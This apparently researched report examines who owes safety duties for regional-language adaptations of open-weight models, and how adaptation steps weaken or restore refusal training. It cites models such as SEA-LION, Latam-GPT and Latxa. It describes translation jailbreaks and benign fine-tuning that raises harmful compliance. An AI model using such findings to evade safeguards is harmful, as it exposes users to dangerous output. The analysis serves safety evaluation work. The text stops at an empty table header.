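# Safety obligations for regional and language-specific versions of open-weight AI models

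## How an open model is adapted to a language, and who could owe safety duties

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine its output) anyone can download, run and modify. The best known are language models, which generate text. Companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba train them mostly on English and a few other widely written languages. Governments, universities, companies and volunteers then train these models further for languages the first developers served poorly, such as Chichewa, Khmer and Basque. The resulting models are called derivatives. Safety obligations for derivatives are duties, legal or otherwise, to ensure that the new model does not generate dangerous instructions or abuse in the language its users speak. Deciding who owes these duties is harder than for a product with one manufacturer, because usually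 one organisation trains the model, another changes it and a third offers it to the public.

Developers usually end a model's training with safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, such as a question about making nerve gas, and to avoid harmful answers. Users can sometimes get around this with a jailbreak, a prompt written to draw out an answer that the training should block. One of the simplest jailbreaks is to translate the request into a language that the safety training barely covered. Some services therefore add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. A ministry's chatbot, for example, might use one to screen every incoming question and drop those it flags before they reach the main model.

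### Why projects adapt instead of starting over

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled datasets, however many people speak it. Saraiki has millions of speakers, far more than Icelandic, but a much smaller presence on the web. In *BYOL*, a Microsoft project that adapted models to Chichewa and Māori, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) classified languages by the number of words they have in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web text. They defined a low-resource language as one with between 5 million and 2 billion words. Below 5 million, they judged direct adaptation infeasible and instead used machine translation into and out of English. They report that fewer than 100 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have enough digital text to matter much in the training of today's models.

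Users get poor service as a result. The four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open-weight model, averaged 65 percent on English tests and 40 percent on Chichewa tests. Many of the Chichewa tests were multiple-choice, so guessing alone would earn a good part of that 40 percent. Further training raised the Chichewa average to 52 percent. Switching to English would help few people in Malawi, where most speak Chichewa or another local language and fewer than 4 percent speak English.

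Training a new model from scratch takes more text than languages such as Chichewa have. Apertus, a Swiss model built this way, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Zamir and colleagues assembled 433 million tokens for Chichewa, of which about a third were English and another third machine-translated.

Adapting an existing model also takes far less computing than training one from scratch. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists about 6 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) for the larger Apertus model. It lists about 76,000 for a Llama-based SEA-LION model of the same size, which the Singaporean programme AI Singapore made for Southeast Asian languages. The chips differ, and such figures often cover only the final training run, but these factors can't fully explain a gap of nearly eighty to one. The saving was possible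 because Meta had already used roughly 6.4 million GPU-hours to train a Llama 3 model of that size. AI Singapore trained its first models from scratch in 2023 because the original LLaMA's licence barred commercial use, and it switched to adaptation once models with more permissive licences appeared. *OpenSeal* (2026) describes the same method for two other notable models for the region, Sailor 2 and SeaLLM 3.

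Apertus and Prelude 9B, by contrast, were trained from scratch. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a training run on up to 4,096 GPUs with text in 1,811 languages. The same project then did the fine-tuning and safety tests, so one team knows the model's whole history. OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium, trained *Prelude 9B* on about 10 trillion tokens using 1,024 GPUs. So far it exists only as a raw model with "no refusal behaviour", which the consortium offers as a foundation for others to fine-tune. Models like these can quickly become bases for further adaptation. The Swiss AI Initiative, which develops Apertus, already reports a version fine-tuned for in-house translation in Ticino.

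### Raw and chat checkpoints

An adapter, the organisation that makes a derivative, begins by choosing a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights. Developers often publish two. The raw checkpoint has only been pretrained on bulk text, so when given a request for a phishing email, it continues with whatever text is likely to follow. The chat checkpoint has also had instruction training and, usually, safety training. An adapter that starts from the raw checkpoint inherits almost no safety training and has to build its own. Starting from the chat checkpoint provides some, but the later steps of adaptation may damage it.

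*Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the two routes by training the raw and chat versions of Llama 2 on the same 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and the same 80,000 or so instruction examples, then testing each on 200 prompts per topic. On prompts about insults, the model built from the raw version gave unsafe answers 66 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the model built from the chat version. On crime the figures were 37.5 and 14.5 percent, while on physical harm and mental health the two hardly differed. The exact rates matter little now, because the models are old and GPT-3.5 graded the answers. But another team's Chinese model, also built from raw Llama but with different training data, gave unsafe answers to only 5 percent of the insult prompts. Starting from a raw model leaves the safety training to whoever adapts it, and the results evidently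 depend on how well they do it.

Developers may choose a base model without considering safety. Zamir and colleagues had three candidate models translate English sentences into Chichewa and back, and chose Gemma 3 because it preserved the meaning best. Developers also cannot always choose between a raw model and a chat model. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* that Microsoft withholds the raw checkpoints of its Phi-3 and Phi-4 models for safety reasons, and that several other developers publish only chat models. By contrast, *TildeOpen 30b* is a raw model for 19 languages, built with European Commission funding. Like Prelude, it was released without instruction training or safety features, so anyone who builds on it inherits neither.

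### What the later steps do to safety training

**Tokenizer.** Before any training, the adapter may change the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Tokenizers built mainly on English split many other scripts into very small fragments, which makes a model slower and more expensive to run. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 takes 3.48 times as many steps for Amharic without added vocabulary as with it. The adapter usually adds about 10,000 frequent tokens that the old vocabulary lacks and sets each one's starting weights to the average of those of the fragments it replaces. The original safety training contained none of these tokens, so a harmful request that uses them has a form that appeared in no refusal example. It is hard to say how much this matters by itself, because continued pretraining always follows. Chat models also depend on special tokens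 that mark where a turn in the conversation begins. Retraining can degrade these, so Yamaguchi and colleagues copy their original weights back in afterwards.

**Continued pretraining** is further training on large amounts of raw text in the target language, from a few hundred million tokens in the Chichewa project to the 1 trillion that *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) gives for a model adapted to Singapore and its neighbours. It teaches the model more of the language than the other methods do, but it does the least for safety. The training changes the weights that produced refusals, and news articles and web pages contain no examples of an assistant declining a request that would help preserve them. Researchers call the general loss of earlier learned behaviour catastrophic forgetting. Chat checkpoints have the most safety behaviour to lose, and some projects start from one.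 *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) describes training the chat version of Llama 3.1 on four GPUs, in one pass over the project's whole corpus.

Adapters can limit the loss. Zamir and colleagues mixed English into the Chichewa text to preserve what the model already knew, and removed toxic material from both. Clean text probably makes a model less abusive, but it doesn't train the model to refuse harmful requests. Another option is LoRA, which uses less computing power by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest fixed. In their comparison, the model learned less Chichewa with LoRA (an average score of 49.6 at best, against 51.8 for full training), and they went on to retrain every weight.

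During **fine-tuning**, the adapter trains the model on a smaller set of examples, usually instructions with good answers. If the project began with a raw checkpoint, this is its first chance to teach the model to refuse requests. Examples are scarce. Aya, a public collection of instructions written by volunteers, has 472 in Burmese. Adapters fill the gap with machine translation or with text from other models. *SEA-LION* (2025) describes a training round with roughly 7.3 million instruction pairs, of which Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 generated about 5 million. Any refusals in such a set reflect the safety training of companies that had no part in the project, and may fit local law and dangers poorly.

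**Preference training** uses data that ranks answers against each other, and the model learns to produce the preferred kind. Original developers do much of their safety training at this step, because a ranking can put a polite refusal above a fluent recipe for poison. If the ranking favours the more obliging answer instead, the step may make the model less likely to refuse. Doing it properly takes people who can judge answers in the target language, and Lu and colleagues describe building such datasets and tests as slow and labour-intensive. The Chichewa and Māori pipeline has no preference stage of its own and goes directly from fine-tuning to merging.

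**Merging.** Model merging combines the weights of two or more related models into one without further training. It works as plain arithmetic. Let B stand for the weights of the raw checkpoint, C for those of the original developer's chat model and L for those of the model the adapter has trained on the new language. Zamir and colleagues compute the merged model as

M = B + α(C − B) + β(L − B).

The difference C − B contains all the changes made by chat and safety training, and L − B contains all the changes made by training on the new language. Huang and colleagues had earlier used the same sum with both coefficients set to one. This reduced unsafe answers on insults to 7.5 percent, lower than for the model that had started from the chat checkpoint. A project that starts from a raw base model can therefore use merging to add the effects of safety training already done on a chat model.

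The transfer is partial. For their Chichewa models, Zamir and colleagues set α to 0.4 and β to 0.6, the values that gave the best average accuracy across Chichewa and English, so the merged model carries two fifths of the chat difference. On ToxiGen, a toxicity test where higher is better, Gemma's own four-billion-parameter chat model scored 81, and the Chichewa model scored 42 before merging and 78 after. On RealToxicityPrompts, where lower is better, the corresponding scores were 0.35, 4.79 and 1.44. Merging closed most of the gap with the chat model on both tests, but both are in English. Zamir and colleagues write that merging is "unlikely to guarantee robust multilingual safety on its own", citing jailbreaks by translation as one reason.

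Huang and colleagues ran into a different problem. In one of their Chinese models, adding the full chat difference made the answers safe, but only 21 percent of the answers to the safety prompts were in Chinese. Halving the difference brought the Chinese back but raised unsafe answers on insults from 2.5 to 47.5 percent. Only a version fine-tuned before the merge did well on both language and safety. *Merge and Conquer* (2026), which tried merging as a less compute-intensive substitute for continued pretraining in languages such as Basque, likewise found that instruction-following still depended partly on the merging procedure. Some projects merge repeatedly. The SEA-LION team merged after its instruction rounds, merged again with other models of the Llama 3.1 family, ran one round of preference training and finished with a merge into Meta's original chat model. Nobody can tell from the recipe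 how much of Meta's safety training remains after these steps, so someone has to test the final model.

**Release.** The adapter decides which weights to publish. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, includes both continued-pretrained base checkpoints and post-trained models under one name, and the next project may build on either. Documentation can include a warning. For example, Hernández-Cano and colleagues advise deploying Apertus only after "extensive use-case alignment and additional testing", which leaves that work to whoever uses the model next.

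### Three actors and three sources of duty

The original developer is the organisation that trained and released the model that others adapt, as Meta did with Llama. It knows its own safety training but may have nobody on staff who reads Khmer. The adapter knows the language but often has incomplete information about how the model was made. Lu and colleagues note that most models called open-source are open only in their weights, with the original data and training process partly undisclosed. The deployer is whoever runs the model in a service that people use, such as a bank or a health ministry. It can see what users ask and how the model responds, but may know nothing about how the model was made.

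In practice, one organization can have more than one of these roles. A ministry that fine-tunes a model and runs it in its own offices is both adapter and deployer. The chain can also have more than three links. Partners in Thailand and Indonesia helped build SEA-LION, and others in the region have since adapted it into more local variants, so AI Singapore is both an adapter of Llama and a supplier of a base model to others. Merging combines several models, so the result has more than one parent model.

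Any of these actors can have a duty to test under a statute or regulation, under licence conditions the original developer sets for using the weights, or under a voluntary commitment, such as a published promise to run safety tests before each release. These sources may place duties on different actors and may leave some actors with none. For example, a volunteer group has no duty to test if no law covers it, the model's licence is permissive, and the group hasn't promised to test.

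## National and community projects and the safety tests they publish

A deployer who wants to know how a derivative handles harmful requests in Thai or Tamil depends largely on what the adapter has published. This is usually a technical report on training and evaluation, and a model card, the description published with the weights on sites such as Hugging Face. AI Singapore has a long record of publishing such material for SEA-LION, including training recipes, a test suite with a safety part, a separate safety benchmark and a set of guard models. It has also told users that it has not aligned some recent models for safety.

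### How AI Singapore trains SEA-LION

AI Singapore, a national programme at the National University of Singapore, builds the SEA-LION models, and the government's National Research Foundation pays for them. By early 2026 the programme had built models on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, according to Thian's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, which draws on an interview with the programme's head of partnerships, Mark Pereira. The version 4.8 models of September 2026 added NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 as a fifth base. SEA-LION models therefore inherit their safety behaviour from five developers. A bank that moved from the Gemma-based version 4 to version 4.8 would exchange Google's safety training for NVIDIA's, and it could learn little about the new model from tests it had run on the old one.

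Even a single version can include models with different starting points. For version 3, the team started one model from the chat checkpoint of Llama 3.1 8B and another from the base checkpoint of Gemma 2 9B. It continued pretraining both on 200 billion tokens, of which 55 percent were in Southeast Asian languages, 25 percent were in English and the rest were code. It then trained them on about 9.5 million instruction pairs, mostly in English and mostly covering mathematics, code and reasoning, before the round in regional languages. Finally, the team merged Google's chat model into the Gemma branch, which brought the weights of a safety-trained model into that branch for the first time.

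*SEA-LION* reports scores for its models after almost every step. On SEA-HELM, the programme's own test suite, the Llama branch averaged 58.0 after its second merge, 51.3 after preference training and 61.8 after the final merge. Preference training improved conversation in all three languages tested but lowered every other regional score. The main results cover language understanding, instruction-following and conversation, but not safety. By testing refusals at the intermediate checkpoints, the team could have shown which step weakened them and whether merging with Meta's chat model restored them. The regional results also cover only Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai and Tamil, although the models support eleven languages. The team explains that languages such as Lao and Khmer lacked proper benchmarks.

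AI Singapore based its main version 4 model on Gemma 3 27B, as Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes, and it also made a smaller model from the chat version of Apertus 8B. It has since come to rely on distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the output of a larger "teacher". For version 4.5, from May 2026, it started with Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B and trained it to imitate a much larger Qwen model.

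In version 4.8 the student writes its own answer to a prompt, and the teacher then assesses it token by token. For each position, let p(x) be the probability that the student gave to a candidate token x, and q(x) the probability that the teacher gave it. Training reduces the sum

Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ),

which grows large when the student favours a token that the teacher considers very unlikely. Suppose a user asks for a phishing email and the student begins to write one. A teacher with good safety training would put nearly all its probability on the opening words of a refusal, so the sum would be large and training would push the student towards refusing.

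Distillation can therefore pass on safety training if the prompts include requests that a model should refuse. AI Singapore took its prompts from its general instruction dataset. *SEA-LION-v4.8* lists instruction-following, multi-turn conversation, tasks for software agents and debates between personas. It mentions neither harmful requests nor separate safety training. The team then merged the distilled models with NVIDIA's released models, and this may have restored some refusals.

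A deployer also can't tell from the report which checkpoint the larger of the two models started from. The smaller one started from a checkpoint that NVIDIA labels as a base model. The configuration table also lists a base model for the larger one, but the text names a different file, the same one that the team merged back in at the end. If the text is right, the larger model probably started from NVIDIA's chat model and so had safety training from the outset.

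### What the SEA-HELM safety score measures

SEA-HELM grew out of an earlier suite, *BHASA* (2023), which asked models to sort social media posts in Indonesian, Vietnamese and Thai into categories such as clean, abusive and hateful. BHASA's developers argued that earlier work on toxicity detection had concentrated on the Western world, and that what makes a text toxic can differ in Asia. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) added a Filipino dataset about elections. Toxicity detection remained the only task listed under safety, and Tamil, the fifth language in the suite, had no safety test.

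This kind of test measures whether a model recognises abuse, not whether it refuses to write it. A model that labels a slur correctly can still produce it on request. The test also doesn't cover weapons, fraud or self-harm, which are the usual subjects of safety training.

The 2026 update extended the suite to Malay and Burmese and added a broader recognition task, in which the model judges whether prompts and responses are culturally inappropriate. The team ran each model eight times and rescaled the scores so that random guessing earns about zero. The table gives the safety scores of the version 4.8 models next to those of the NVIDIA models they came from.

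| Model | Burmese | Filipino | Indonesian | Malay | Tamil | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30B | 0.0 | 32.8 | 54.4 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 56.7 | 40.5 |
| SEA-LION v4.8, 30B | 0.0 | 37.9 | 46.1 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 45.8 | 48.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 120B | 0.0 | 45.2 | 55.2 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 47.4 |
| SEA-LION v4.8, 120B | 10.2 | 41.9 | 49.3 | 34.7 | 65.6 | 32.3 | 47.5 |

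The smaller SEA-LION model scored 51.6 across the whole suite, compared with 46.9 for Nemotron 3 Nano, but its average safety score over the seven languages was lower, at 29.0 compared with 30.2.

The larger model's average safety score rose from 28.5 to 40.2, and more than 90% of that gain came from Tamil and Burmese, where the NVIDIA model had scored zero. Its score for Tamil language understanding also rose, from 17.9 to 80.0. The most likely explanation is that better understanding of Tamil enabled the model to recognise harmful Tamil text. In Indonesian, which NVIDIA's models already handled well, the safety score fell at both model sizes, by eight and six points.

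Adaptation raised the smaller model's score for following instructions in Burmese from 15.5 to 53.1, but its Burmese safety score stayed at zero. This is more worrying than the zeros alone would be, because the model became far more useful to Burmese speakers, including those with bad intentions, with no measured improvement in telling harmful Burmese from harmless. The model may still refuse harmful requests because of behavior it learned in English, but a recognition test can't show whether it does.

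### Testing the answers themselves

A separate benchmark, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), comes closer. It contains 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses in English and seven regional languages, and is a project of AI Singapore and partners with money from the same national fund. The team hired 50 speakers of the regional languages, tested their English and their understanding of the task, and kept those who passed.

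The general part of the benchmark consists of 600 prompt-and-response pairs from three English safety datasets, which the team machine-translated and the annotators corrected. For the "in-the-wild" part, native speakers wrote equal numbers of safe and harmful prompts on 1,338 local topics, such as festivals, landmarks and public figures. One Thai example is a request for a post insisting that sky lanterns don't disturb aircraft. The "content generation" part is based on lists of things people should not do in each country. Its prompts are requests to encourage these things or explain how to do them.

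The benchmark was designed mainly to test guard models, but an appendix reports the percentage of answers judged safe for each of eleven chat models. Three of these are SEA-LION models, which can be compared with the chat models of the families they came from. "Regional" figures are averages over the Southeast Asian languages.

| Model | General, English | General, regional | In-the-wild, English | In-the-wild, regional | Content generation, English | Content generation, regional |
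|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.9 | 91.8 | 85.6 | 72.1 | 92.6 | 76.4 |
| SEA-LION v3 9B | 94.1 | 90.1 | 88.7 | 81.3 | 94.2 | 83.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 70.9 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| SEA-LION v3 70B | 96.3 | 94.2 | 91.3 | 80.9 | 95.2 | 90.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.8 | 95.2 | 88.9 | 84.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| SEA-LION v4 27B | 95.3 | 94.3 | 88.1 | 83.8 | 86.2 | 87.4 |

Tasawong and colleagues conclude that SEA-LION models are more robust than their base models on the cultural parts. This is true of both version 3 models, which gave safe answers about nine or ten points more often on in-the-wild prompts in regional languages. But version 4 did slightly worse than Google's Gemma 3 in five of the six columns, by margins small enough to be noise. AI Singapore's adaptation made the older models safer but not the newer one, because Gemma 3 was already about as safe in these languages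 as in English.

The percentages also look more reassuring than they should because they average over harmful and harmless prompts, and half of the in-the-wild prompts are harmless. If nearly all the unsafe answers came from the harmful half, the 83.8 percent for version 4 would mean it complied with roughly one in three harmful prompts.

The grading also has problems. Guard models and chat models judged the answers, and the judges differed between columns. Gemma 3 27B judged the cultural answers in regional languages, so it graded its own answers and those of the SEA-LION model derived from it. Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, judged the general part. In the benchmark's own error analysis, it labelled about two fifths of the harmful answers to harmful prompts as safe, so the share of unsafe answers in the general columns may well be higher than the table suggests.

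A model can also score well by refusing everything. The team therefore measured how often each model gave a real response, but the published figures probably contain an error, because they are identical to the decimal for several different models. It is unclear whether version 3 became safer or only refuses more often.

Local norms make it harder to define a safe answer. The annotators applied the usual categories of harm, plus a rule that text must be culturally appropriate under a country's "tradition and regulation". They disagreed more about cultural content than about ordinary harms, and were split, for example, on whether criticism of the Thai royal family was safe. The team added a third label, "sensitive", for cases without a clear majority, and about half of the content-generation prompts received it. The annotators marked as unsafe a Burmese request for a blog post arguing that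 criticism of Buddhism is acceptable. A rule about cultural appropriateness can protect people from provocation that leads to violence, but under it a refusal to discuss religion or the monarchy can also count as a safety success, which matters when a state sponsors the test. A government that required tests in local languages would have to decide whether to test for respect for local taboos.

### The SEA-Guard models

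Existing guard models did worse on the regional languages than on English, so the same five researchers built their own. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) describes three sizes, the two smaller ones built from Qwen-based SEA-LION models and the largest from Gemma 3 12B. The benchmark study had given good reason to expect regional training to help. When instructed to consider the norms of the country in question, SEA-LION v4 classified culturally sensitive prompts in regional languages 7.3 points better, while GPT-4o did slightly worse.

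Nearly all the training data is synthetic. One SEA-LION model wrote prompts on 53 cultural themes, taking on the persona of someone of a given age, sex and country, and four models wrote responses. The labels came from a model as well. For each example it reasoned ten separate times, and each time it chose a point on a five-step scale from safe (0) to harmful (1) in steps of 0.25. If P(c) is the share of the ten runs that chose step c, and s(c) is the value of that step, the harmfulness score of an example x is

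h(x) = Σ s(c) P(c).

Scores below 0.33 count as safe, scores above 0.66 as harmful and those in between as sensitive. If six runs give "sensitive" (0.5) and four give "harmful" (1), the average is 0.7 and the example counts as harmful, even though most runs rated it sensitive. The combined label reflects uncertainty that a single run would often have missed. The method is more than a hundred times slower than an ordinary guard model, so the team used it only to prepare data.

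Removing repetitive examples left about 870,000 per language. Thirty-two native speakers then checked a hundred each, rating 80 percent as good and 12 percent as awkwardly written but correctly labelled. The remaining 8 percent were poor in both writing and labelling, and most of these were in Burmese, where the generating model sometimes mixed in Thai and English. If the sample is representative, the seven regional datasets contain about half a million of these poor examples.

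The team compared guard models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a classifier catches harmful items without flagging harmless ones, up to a perfect score of 100. On culturally specific prompts, the largest SEA-Guard averaged 80.0, compared with 78.0 for Google's ShieldGemma 27B and 74.6 for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B. It also scored highest on culturally specific responses, with 74.3 against Qwen3Guard's 72.8. On general harmful content, it was ahead on prompts and slightly behind on responses.

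The averages combine prompts of very different difficulty. In regional languages, the largest SEA-Guard model scored 99.0 on in-the-wild prompts but only 61.7 on content-generation prompts, where recognizing harm depends on knowing a local taboo. The lower score is still well above Llama Guard 3's 44.1, but it leaves many errors. The researchers who built SEA-Guard also wrote the benchmark and decided what it counts as culturally harmful, so an independent test would be more convincing.

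### What the model cards ask of users

Despite this work, AI Singapore states under out-of-scope use in the card for its chat model *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* that "The model has not been aligned for safety." It adds that "Developers and users should perform their own safety fine-tuning and related security measures," and then disclaims liability. The same wording appears in the card for an earlier model with image input, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL*.

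Taken literally, the notice is too pessimistic, because both models started from Qwen chat models and presumably kept some of Alibaba's safety training. It is accurate about AI Singapore's contribution, since the card describes the post-training as only distillation and merging. It is probably also meant to limit legal risk. But a small company in Manila or Yangon would find the advice hard to follow, because safety fine-tuning in Filipino or Burmese takes examples, annotators and computing power, and AI Singapore has far more of these than most of its users.

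The card also states that the model "was not tested for robustness against adversarial prompting". Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means having people or programs try to provoke harmful answers, for example by disguising a request or spreading it over several turns. Native speakers did valuable work writing and correcting many of the prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench, but the benchmark isn't red-teaming, because each prompt is a single request and nobody adjusted it after seeing how the model replied.

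Pereira was more confident in the interview with Thian, arguing that SEA-LION's fluency makes it more resilient to jailbreaks in languages other than English. The general part of SEA-SafeguardBench offers some evidence for this, because it consists of English requests translated into regional languages. Llama 3.1 70B gave safe answers 7.3 points less often in regional languages than in English, while the SEA-LION model of the same size did so only 2.1 points less often. Gemma 3 had no such gap for SEA-LION to reduce. These results support the claim for one older model and simple translation, but version 4.5 comes with an explicit statement that no one tested it on anything harder.

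Pereira also recommended SEA-Guard as an additional layer of protection. Deployers who download a SEA-LION model have to install and run the guard separately, so they decide whether to use it. The guard is of little use to Khmer speakers because the team didn't train it on Khmer.

### Latam-GPT and other derivatives

Latam-GPT shows how much can depend on the starting checkpoint. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) describes the model as Llama 3.1 70B further trained on more than 300 billion tokens of Spanish, Portuguese and English. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates the project, which has gathered court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*. The Buenos Aires Times (2026) puts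 its cost at US$550,000, funded mainly by the Development Bank of Latin America and CENIA's own resources.

Latam-GPT started from Meta's raw checkpoint. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* identifies this as the base model for Meta's own chat model, and lists instruction fine-tuning as the step after continued pretraining. The model's name on the LatamGPT Hugging Face account, Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0, is consistent with this, since SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. If those were the only two steps, Latam-GPT has none of the safety training that Meta gave its chat model, and any refusals come mostly from the fine-tuning examples. A "Built with Llama" label would then mislead buyers about its safety training.

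The weights came out before the full documentation. The hosting company Featherless dates their publication to 29 May 2026 in *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (2026). CENIA's model card lists commercial use among the intended uses and says a forthcoming technical report will detail the training stages, the evaluation methods and the model's main limitations. Companies could therefore build on the model before they could read how its makers had evaluated it.

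These projects also cannot rely on Meta's safety results. *Local Knowledge at a Price* reports that Latam-GPT scored 45.8 on a broad Spanish knowledge test, compared with 61.5 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 78.8 on school mathematics, compared with 88.8. These tests don't measure safety, but a model that differs this much from Meta's in ordinary tasks may differ just as much in what it refuses.

The Basque project Latxa has switched to building on a chat model. *Latxa* (2024) describes continued pretraining of Llama 2 on 10 billion tokens, with half a million English documents included to limit forgetting. For a later model, HiTZ, a research centre at the University of the Basque Country, started from the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. It has since released a second version, *Latxa-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-v2*. Starting from the chat version gave the Basque model some of Meta's safety training, which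 it may not have kept after further training.

Two public bodies in Singapore started from different versions of the same Llama model. AI Singapore built version 3 of its model on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. *MERaLiON-TextLLM* (2025) reports that the Institute for Infocomm Research, a government laboratory, started from the base version and trained it further in English, Chinese and Indonesian. According to the *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), the developers of AMALIA, a model for European Portuguese, started earlier still. They changed the last phase of pretraining of EuroLLM-9B, an open European model, and then fine-tuned the result to follow instructions. AMALIA could hardly have inherited any refusals, since chat training comes after that phase.

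The table lists these starting points alongside those of two projects from the previous section, the Macedonian model and the Microsoft models for Chichewa and Māori.

| Model | Languages | Base | Starting checkpoint | Main later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v3 8B | Southeast Asian | Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | Continued pretraining, fine-tuning, preference training, merging |
| SEA-LION v3 9B | Southeast Asian | Gemma 2 9B | Raw | The same, including a merge with Google's chat model |
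| SEA-LION v4 8B | Southeast Asian | Apertus 8B | Chat | Post-training in English and regional languages |
| SEA-LION v4.5 27B | Southeast Asian | Qwen3.6 27B | Chat | Distillation, merging |
| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | Southeast Asian | Nemotron 3 Nano | Raw | Continued pretraining, fine-tuning, distillation, merging |
| Latam-GPT | Spanish, Portuguese | Llama 3.1 70B | Raw | Continued pretraining, fine-tuning |
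| Latxa (2024) | Basque | Llama 2 | Raw | Continued pretraining |
| Latxa 3.1 70B | Basque | Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | Further training on Basque text |
| MERaLiON | Chinese, Indonesian | Llama 3.1 8B | Raw | Continued pretraining |
| AMALIA | European Portuguese | EuroLLM-9B | Raw | New final pretraining phase, fine-tuning |
| BYOL | Chichewa, Māori | Gemma 3 | Raw | Continued pretraining, fine-tuning, merging with Google's chat model |
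| Macedonian model | Macedonian | Llama 3.1 | Chat | Continued pretraining |

A deployer can't infer the starting checkpoint from the base model's name, the country or the kind of sponsor. The table shows both raw and chat starts for Llama 3.1, SEA-LION and Latxa. Adapters would help their users by stating in the model card which checkpoint they used, whether they later merged in a chat model, and in which languages they tested the final weights for safety. Naming the test languages matters even where results exist, since the toxicity scores for the Chichewa models, for example, came from tests in English.

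The risks also vary with a model's purpose. The Buenos Aires Times mentions UlizaLLama, which provides health services to Swahili-speaking expectant mothers in Kenya. A hate speech test would not detect a dangerous answer about bleeding in pregnancy, so a project like this needs its own tests regardless of the base model's scores.

A basic check by native speakers is not very expensive, though cost is a plausible reason for leaving such tests out. Tasawong and colleagues paid their reviewers 18 dollars an hour. If each of the 3,200 reviews had taken five minutes, the total would have been about 4,800 dollars, less than one percent of the reported cost of Latam-GPT. A project could learn a lot from reviewing a few thousand answers in its own language, although writing a new benchmark or retraining a model costs much more.

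Qualified annotators may be harder to find than funding. For SEA-SafeguardBench, Tasawong and colleagues found no annotators for Laos, Cambodia, Brunei or East Timor who met their requirements. SEA-Guard then left out Khmer and Lao because there was no benchmark for them. Yet AI Singapore lists both languages as supported by SEA-LION version 3, and it trained version 4.8 on both.

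## What training on a new language does to a model's safety behaviour

Scores for a finished derivative can't show how training on the new language affected its refusals, because fine-tuning, preference training and merging also changed its weights. Researchers isolate the effect by training a chat model only on harmless examples and comparing its harmful-compliance rate (the share of harmful test requests it answers instead of refusing) before and after. They call the change safety drift, and the rate can rise or fall.

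The first experiments were in English. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then tested both with 330 harmful instructions they had written based on the uses prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's policies. Training on a handful of harmful examples removed most of the models' safety behaviour. Training on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, also made the models' answers more harmful, though less so. Someone adapting a model in good faith could therefore weaken its refusals without noticing.

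Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, using versions of the same two collections that contain no safety-related questions. Harmful compliance rose substantially in every case. They also trained each model five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model's harmful-compliance rate ranged from 73 to 82 percent across seeds, so differences of a few points between single training runs mean little.

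### Harmless examples in nine languages

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest multilingual evidence in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They used six small chat models, namely Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion. They generated 1,000 English examples with another model, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and machine-translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned each model with LoRA on one language at a time, using three random seeds and two training lengths, with some runs at a gentler setting. Including the six originals, they had 357 models to test.

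Hawkins and colleagues tested each model on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics, in English and in the new language it was trained on. Native speakers reviewed every translated request and rewrote any whose meaning had changed. A grading model then decided whether each answer, translated back into English, complied with the request.

After one pass through the 1,000 Portuguese examples, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. On the English test, the versions of this model trained in other languages generally complied less often than the original, so a developer who tested only in English could have concluded that the training had made the model safer.

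Hawkins and colleagues give exact rates for the smallest model in each family in two of the translated languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model answered before and after one pass of training.

| Model | Training language | English test, before | English test, after | Test in training language, before | Test in training language, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
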